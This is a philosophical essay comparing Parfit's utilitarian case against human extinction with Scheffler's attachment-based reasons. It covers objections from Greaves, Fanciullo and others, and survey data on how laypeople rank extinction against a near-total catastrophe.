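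Scheffler gives priority to what exists or has existed over what never has. He isn't proposing that people matter less the later they live, and Crocker observes that his interest in the order of generations doesn't obviously involve more concern for the nearer ones. Critics may call this priority an irrational bias towards the status quo, and Scheffler replies that he can't see what the alternative would be. Nobody could be as attached to every painting that anyone will ever paint as to the paintings we have. We could try to be attached to nothing, but that ideal rules out all attachment, whatever its direction in time.

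Scheffler is convincing about attachment, but attachment may not be the right guide to which outcome is better. In Parfit's non-identity case, Clare can't yet be attached to either of her possible children, but she can still see that she ought to wait to have a child.

In *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, Scheffler (2021) notes that Sidgwick and John Rawls disagreed about many things but both thought it rational to care equally about all parts of one's life. Sidgwick believed this was common sense, but Scheffler thinks he was almost certainly mistaken, and that Parfit's discussion in *Reasons and Persons* shows why. Most of us would rather have had two hours of pain yesterday than have one hour of it tomorrow. Thomas Nagel, writing in the London Review of Books in February 2026, says that Parfit thought this preference irrational. A footnote in *Old Age and the Preference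 for the Future* instead attributes to Parfit the claim that the preference is bad for us.

Scheffler (2025), in *One Life to Lead*, argues that people who became thoroughly neutral about time would find it hard to keep up the relationships they most value, and that rationality doesn't require such neutrality. His main example is grief, which we think it right to let fade, even though the person we lost is still dead, because our reasons for getting on with life gradually regain their force. Martin (2026), in *All in good time*, agrees that we should reject Parfit's temporal neutrality but thinks there are more fundamental reasons to do so than our relationships. He also points out that Scheffler conditionally accepts a revised version of one of Parfit's arguments.

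None of this does much to weaken Parfit's argument about extinction. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler’s stance on time neutrality* (2025), suggests that neutrality may be wrong for personal decisions and still right for impersonal judgments of social welfare. Parfit's ranking of the three outcomes is an impersonal judgment, so it can be correct even if Scheffler is right about pain and grief. In the new book, Scheffler keeps his 2018 position on humanity's survival. In a passage quoted in Esoteric Revue's *One Life to Lead* (2025), he denies that we face the future as "independently defined agents confronting an array of actual and possible beneficiaries". He says our values already include assumptions about our place between our predecessors and our successors.

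### Greaves's objection

Greaves thinks Scheffler has exaggerated his distance from utilitarianism. She argues that each of his supposed reasons must be either a self-interested reason, a description of our caring that isn't a reason, or a moral reason of the sort utilitarians already recognise.

Reasons of interest are the most likely to be selfish. Greaves writes that, with the happiness of quadrillions of people at stake, it would be "somewhat grotesque" to dwell instead on how much better I feel about my own life as I cycle to work or hang out the laundry. She also wonders whether it is healthy to want future people to need us, and she doubts that their existence makes our lives more valuable. It may only be true that, if they are going to exist, we live better by helping them.

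Scheffler had already rejected the selfish reading, which he considered a common misunderstanding of *Death and the Afterlife*. He says that we have an interest in the survival of future generations partly because they already matter to us, and that this interest isn't the only reason they matter. His evidence, as Meijers and Wolters present it, is that the end of humanity would bring us grief, not just annoyance at our interrupted projects. People also devote their lives to work whose main benefits will come after they are dead, which would be strange if they cared only about themselves.

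Greaves answers that this makes reasons of interest redundant. They add nothing to reasons of love and valuation if the basic fact is that future people matter to us, and nothing to utilitarianism if the basic fact is that future people simply matter. She seems to be right, but her objection doesn't undermine the reasons of love and valuation themselves.

Greaves suspects that those two merely describe what we care about. Anyone who asks why we should worry about future generations can also ask why we should love humanity, or why we should want beautiful singing to continue after we are gone. Scheffler, however, means to say what we have reason to do. On his account, someone who values a friendship is *justified* in thinking that she has reasons to help her friend that other people don't have. Meijers and Wolters also read the book as making a claim about normative reasons that aren't moral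 ones, and that hold insofar as we are right to value what we do. Your reason for visiting a friend in hospital needn't be that you will enjoy it, and it would be odd to say that you went to raise total well-being. Nor are you just reporting that you are fond of her when you give your reason. This looks like a reason that Greaves's three groups leave out. Greaves can still insist that we should love humanity only if it is worth loving. Scheffler has to accept that, but friends are worth loving too, and not because of what they add to total well-being.

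Greaves regards the third group as the most charitable reading, on which future generations matter, decent people recognise this, and so they come to love humanity and enjoy working for its future. She adds that utilitarians needn't talk about duty. They can say that we have moral reasons, potentially very powerful ones, to make the history of the world go better. They also needn't treat sympathy as the only motive, since John Stuart Mill and others had a richer moral psychology. This is a fair reply to Scheffler's question about motives, and he has never claimed that his reasons should replace moral ones. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, Scheffler (2021) says that they may "complement and cooperate with" our moral motivations.

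Meijers and Wolters question how much weight Scheffler's reasons carry. They compare them to a list of the non-moral reasons that people in rich countries have to reduce global poverty, which might be accurate but would be trivial beside the badness of poverty itself. The analogy works only if extinction is bad in a comparable way, and that is harder to show, because poor people exist and the people whom extinction would prevent never will. If Parfit's argument fails, Scheffler's reasons may be most of the reasons we have to prevent extinction. Meijers and Wolters value them as a fallback because they hold even if nobody solves the puzzles of population ethics. They also suggest a way to give these reasons moral force. If justice requires us to protect other people's ability to lead lives they find valuable, and that ability depends on humanity's having a future, then we owe it to our contemporaries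 to secure one.

### Does humanity matter apart from our attachments?

According to Meijers and Wolters, Scheffler also accepts weaker reasons that don't depend on attachment to humanity. Fanciullo cites page 103 of the book for reasons that come from the value of humanity itself, which are reasons to try to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, in conditions that let people flourish. This narrows the gap with Parfit, because both philosophers then think that even someone who has never cared about humanity has a reason to prevent its extinction.

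Meijers and Wolters go further and say that Scheffler has an axiology after all. They argue that anyone who has a reason to bring about a flourishing future instead of an empty one ranks the flourishing future higher, though perhaps regardless of how many people it contains. This inference is open to doubt, because I can have a reason to keep a promise even if keeping it won't make the world better.

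Johann Frick offers a third position in a 2017 paper listed in Scheffler's bibliography. By Fanciullo's account, Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, like natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, and that anyone who responds properly to this value will be disposed to ensure humanity's survival. On this view, the reason to ensure its survival applies to people who feel no attachment to humanity, and it doesn't come from the benefits of existence to extra people. The reason gives way if future lives would be very bad.

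Fanciullo thinks that Frick's view and Scheffler's attachment-independent reasons share a fault. If everyone's life in the future were barely worth living, both philosophers would presumably still prefer that future to extinction. But if those lives were replaced one at a time with lives barely not worth living, the final future would presumably be worse than extinction, so at some point the futures must stop being better than extinction. If that happens as soon as the bad lives outnumber the good, humanity's own value is so small that a single life can cancel it. If it happens later, any exact point looks arbitrary. Frick or Scheffler could say that some of the futures in between are imprecisely equal to extinction, as Einstein and Bach are to each other, but then they would have to say where imprecise equality stops. On a view that counts only welfare, the change comes exactly where total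 welfare reaches zero.

This is a real difficulty, but it arises whenever we weigh two very different things. City planners deciding whether to demolish a medieval church to build a hospital can't say exactly how many beds would justify it, but they can be sure that one is too few. Fanciullo's alternative is precise because it simply adds up welfare, which also leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

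## Where the two views give different answers, and what surveys found

Parfit and Scheffler both wanted to separate the loss of humanity's future from the horror of mass death. Parfit compared two wars with almost the same death toll, while Scheffler imagined a world in which nobody dies early. Scheffler doesn't seem to have said what his reasons imply about Parfit's wars, so we have to work it out.

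### Killing 99 per cent or everyone

Some of Scheffler's reasons apply mostly to the first 99 per cent of deaths, because those deaths would destroy much of what people are attached to. In his lectures on the afterlife, he says we want a "personalized relation to the future", which we get largely from people who will outlive and remember us. They make the future seem "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. If a war killed 99 per cent of people at random, someone with a hundred friends and relatives could expect one of them to survive. A language with half a million speakers would be left with about 5,000.

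Scheffler's other reasons apply mostly to the last 1 per cent. If the survivors rebuild, people will still sing, study physics and benefit from a cure for cancer. Humanity, which he thinks we love, will still exist. He could therefore agree with Parfit that the step from 99 to 100 per cent is the greater one, but only if love of humanity outweighs love of one's family and language. He offers no way to compare the two, so his view doesn't support Parfit's claim that the last step is "very much" greater.

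The two views differ more clearly if the future is short. Suppose humanity will die out in ten thousand years whatever happens. On the earlier assumptions (a billion people at a time, each living for a century), 10^11 more people would live instead of 10^16. For a utilitarian, the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone would then be about twenty times the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, instead of two million times. Scheffler's reasons would hardly change, because ten thousand years is long enough for almost any research project to produce results.

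### How long humanity has to last

The boy in *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe will end someday raises a problem for Scheffler. Scheffler thinks that much of what we do would lose its point if humanity were about to end, yet he takes it as a given that we mostly aren't troubled by knowing it will end eventually. To keep our equanimity, he says, we only need humanity to survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period after our own deaths". He isn't sure that we have a reason for this, but he guesses that we don't know how to think about billions of years because we so rarely have to.

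This is candid, but it suggests that we are calm only because we lack the imagination to be upset. His own examples offer a better answer. A bridge has done its job if people cross it safely for two hundred years, and the end of the universe doesn't change that. This answer works less well for love of humanity, since we can still be sorry that a ninety-year-old friend we love won't live to a hundred.

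Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that because humans will die out some day, it makes no difference from an impersonal perspective whether this happens sooner or later. According to Scheffler, Lenman also thinks we have good "generation-centred reasons" to prefer that it happen later, though other considerations can defeat them. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds the impersonal part of the argument convincing.

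Parfit would think the date of extinction matters. He assumes a billion lives per century, so if humanity died out after half a billion years instead of a billion, 5 × 10^15 fewer people would live. The certainty of extinction doesn't make its date unimportant, just as the certainty of death doesn't make it unimportant whether someone dies at twenty or eighty. But this reply works only if extra good lives make an outcome better, which Lenman's supporters can deny.

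Parfit discussed a case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons*. In one future, ten billion people live extremely well for two thousand years, until the sun grows hotter and ends human history. In another, people live even better over the same period, then dig caves where their descendants survive for many thousands of years more. Life in the caves is much poorer but still worth living. Parfit thought it absurd to call the future with the caves worse. He then imagined the early generations giving up a little so that some of the cave-dwellers could gain much more, which seems better still. Repeating this step leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which everyone who ever lives is about as badly off as the original cave-dwellers.

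On Scheffler's view, people's reasons for digging the caves depend on when they live. For people alive at the start, humanity has two thousand years ahead of it whether or not the caves are dug, and that may be all they need. Those alive when scientists predict the disaster would badly want the caves. In his last paper, Parfit denied that the better of two outcomes can depend on when we compare them. But he allowed that we might defensibly give smaller benefits to people who already exist instead of greater benefits to future people, even though this makes things go worse. He warned that if every generation did so, they might "together wreck the Earth". This leaves some room for Scheffler's reasons, as long as they are reasons for acting and not claims about which outcome is better.

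### How many people there should be

Suppose humanity lasts equally long in two futures but is larger in one. Parfit held that if people are equally well off in both, the future with twice as many people is better. He also held that if the total benefit is the same, it is better for fewer people to share it, so a population at well-being level 100 is better than one twice as large at level 50. He found it harder to choose between a population at level 100 and one twice as large at level 75, where the total is 50% higher but each person gets 25% less.

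Scheffler's reasons favour a larger population over a smaller one only if the smaller one couldn't keep its traditions going. A billion people can sustain physics and singing, and loving humanity doesn't require wanting as many people as possible to exist.

I think Scheffler's answer is the more believable of the two. Over a billion years, a population of ten billion adds up to 10^17 lives, and a population of one billion adds up to 10^16. If humanity soon shrank peacefully from ten billion to one billion and stayed there, 9 × 10^16 possible people would never live. If it instead died out right after shrinking, only another 10^16 would never live. A utilitarian who assumes people would be equally happy at either size has to say the shrinking would be nine times as bad as the extinction. Parfit's final view may avoid this conclusion, because he also counted how much each person benefits. Shrinking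 wouldn't change that amount, but extinction would leave nobody to benefit.

### Successors who aren't human

In a footnote, Scheffler supposes that humans are about to disappear but that a new species of nonhuman persons will emerge on earth. If the prospect of this new species would restore our confidence in what we do, perhaps we care about persons in general, and if it wouldn't, perhaps we care about humans in particular. A third possibility is that we care about whoever will share our values and carry on our traditions, in which case nonhumans who did so might do just as well as humans.

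Scheffler says that these questions are empirical and extremely difficult to answer. He thinks the new species might provide some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours. He doubts that it would seem as good to us as our own survival, partly because it might not give us a personalized relation to the future. He points out that we want humans to survive even though we know that their values will change in ways we wouldn't welcome.

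A utilitarian would not regret the replacement if the newcomers were as numerous and as happy as we would have been, and would welcome it if they were happier. Someone who believes in ideal goods would ask how good their science, art and institutions would become. Having to rediscover calculus would delay them only briefly compared with a billion years. Parfit wrote of what "our successors" might achieve in the galaxy, and neither of his arguments requires those successors to be human.

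Mogensen observes that people who want to conserve existing things of value will naturally define humanity by mental and physical similarity to people now, which would exclude radically alien descendants. Others might accept very strange descendants whose values had changed for good reasons. He also imagines billions of minds running on computers, copied from human brains and still much like ours, and thinks many of us would see this as very different from extinction. Scheffler could probably agree, since their history would be continuous with ours.

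### A future of mostly bad lives

If future lives would contain more suffering than happiness, a utilitarian should prefer extinction. Parfit wrote in his last paper that the pessimists' bleak view was "fairly plausible" in earlier centuries, but that our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering, so he disagreed with the pessimists partly about the facts. Someone who believes in ideal goods might want even a miserable civilization to continue if it kept producing great mathematics, although misery on that scale would be hard to reconcile with a just world community.

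Scheffler wants humanity to flourish as well as survive, so he needn't want it to survive in torment. Someone who loves a friend in incurable agony may hope for the friend's death, and someone who loves humanity could similarly hope for its extinction. He says less about how bad things would have to get before that hope made sense.

Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction*, objects that utilitarians can't explain why extinction would be terrible if it prevented a utopia but not if it prevented a dystopia. The dystopia may contain more net happiness, for instance if it has vastly more people and their lives are barely worth living. Parfit's final view is closer to Scheffler's here than to utilitarianism. Parfit can say that each person in the utopia benefits far more, and Scheffler can say that people in the dystopia don't flourish.

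### A generation that doesn't care

Parfit would think the end of human history very bad even if nobody in his case of the thousand-year lives minded it, because what future people would miss out on doesn't depend on whether anybody cares about them.

Most of Scheffler's reasons depend on people caring. By "we", he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, however many people that is. A few characters in P. D. James's novel are untroubled by the end of humanity, because they lack imagination or are extraordinarily egotistical. If a whole generation were like them and valued nothing that depended on humanity having a future, the only reasons that would apply to them would be the weaker ones in Scheffler's 2018 book, which come from the value of humanity itself.

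People may care more about humanity's future than they think, though. Scheffler thinks we take that future so much for granted that we seldom notice how much depends on it. A scientist may say she doesn't mind what happens after her death, yet spend her career on a disease that nobody will cure in her lifetime. Scheffler can show her that her work commits her to caring. He also warns that people who believe in a personal afterlife may accept the disappearance of life on earth too readily. Parfit could tell such people that they are overlooking an enormous loss, even if nothing they already value depends on preventing it.

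### What most people think

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess that most people would think the step from peace to 99 per cent killed is greater than the step from 99 to 100 per cent. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. They then gave 1,251 Britons one of five versions of Parfit's comparison, replacing nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and the 99 per cent death toll with 80 per cent, to make recovery more plausible. In each version, between 78 and 90 per cent of participants ranked no catastrophe best and the 100 per cent catastrophe worst. The researchers asked only these participants which step was greater. They later repeated the study with 855 Americans.

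| Version | Britons who thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was greater | Americans who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people infertile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants will enjoy a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

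Parfit correctly guessed what most people would think. His guess was probably harder to confirm with a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people than with one that killed 99 per cent, because killing 99 per cent would leave fewer people to die in the final step to extinction and make recovery less likely.

The infertility version most resembles Scheffler's scenario. When no one was killed, the share of Britons who thought the last step was greater doubled, but the increase among Americans was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Slightly more than half of the Britons still thought the step to 80 per cent infertility was greater. This is mildly awkward for Scheffler, since humanity would survive if a fifth of people could still have children. But infertility on that scale would also be a personal tragedy for billions of people, and some participants may have been thinking of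 them.

The survey doesn't test Scheffler's afterlife conjecture, because participants compared outcomes and weren't asked whether their own activities would still seem worthwhile. Scheffler concedes that guesses about our reactions to doomsday are "of questionable reliability and in any case impossible to verify".

The promise of a much better future made the biggest difference, as we would expect if people share Parfit's view that the badness of extinction depends on what it prevents. But Schubert and colleagues also told participants in this version that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. People who cared about lost happiness, lost achievements or the survival of what they already valued could all have given the same answer. Americans in the first survey were close to neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a scale from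 1 to 7. This suggests that many of them don't firmly hold the belief that the utilitarian argument depends on.

In both countries, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to think the last step was greater. The researchers suggest that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view. They also surveyed people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, and 24 of the 28 who answered the question about the plain version thought the last step was greater. But many of these people had probably already met Parfit's argument, since the researchers recruited them through groups devoted to existential risk and a newsletter of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways of doing good. Even if everyone agreed with Parfit after reflection, his ranking could still be mistaken.

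Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China about extinction more generally, without repeating the comparison of three outcomes. In three surveys, 66 to 70 per cent thought extinction would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. When Americans rated a list of reasons, their strongest endorsements went to the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. Both philosophers could accept the first reason, Parfit because progress would stop and Scheffler because people already value what they have inherited.

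Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight social priorities, behind reducing homelessness and improving law and order. Coleman and colleagues spent ten to fifteen minutes teaching some participants to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size, as a utilitarian would, but this didn't lead them to give reducing extinction risk a higher priority. The low ranking is compatible with Scheffler's view, because he never claimed that people generally work harder for humanity's survival than for their own. He hoped that people who recognised how much they depend on future generations would become more determined to act on those generations' behalf. Researchers could test this by explaining his argument to participants instead of teaching them the utilitarian calculation.
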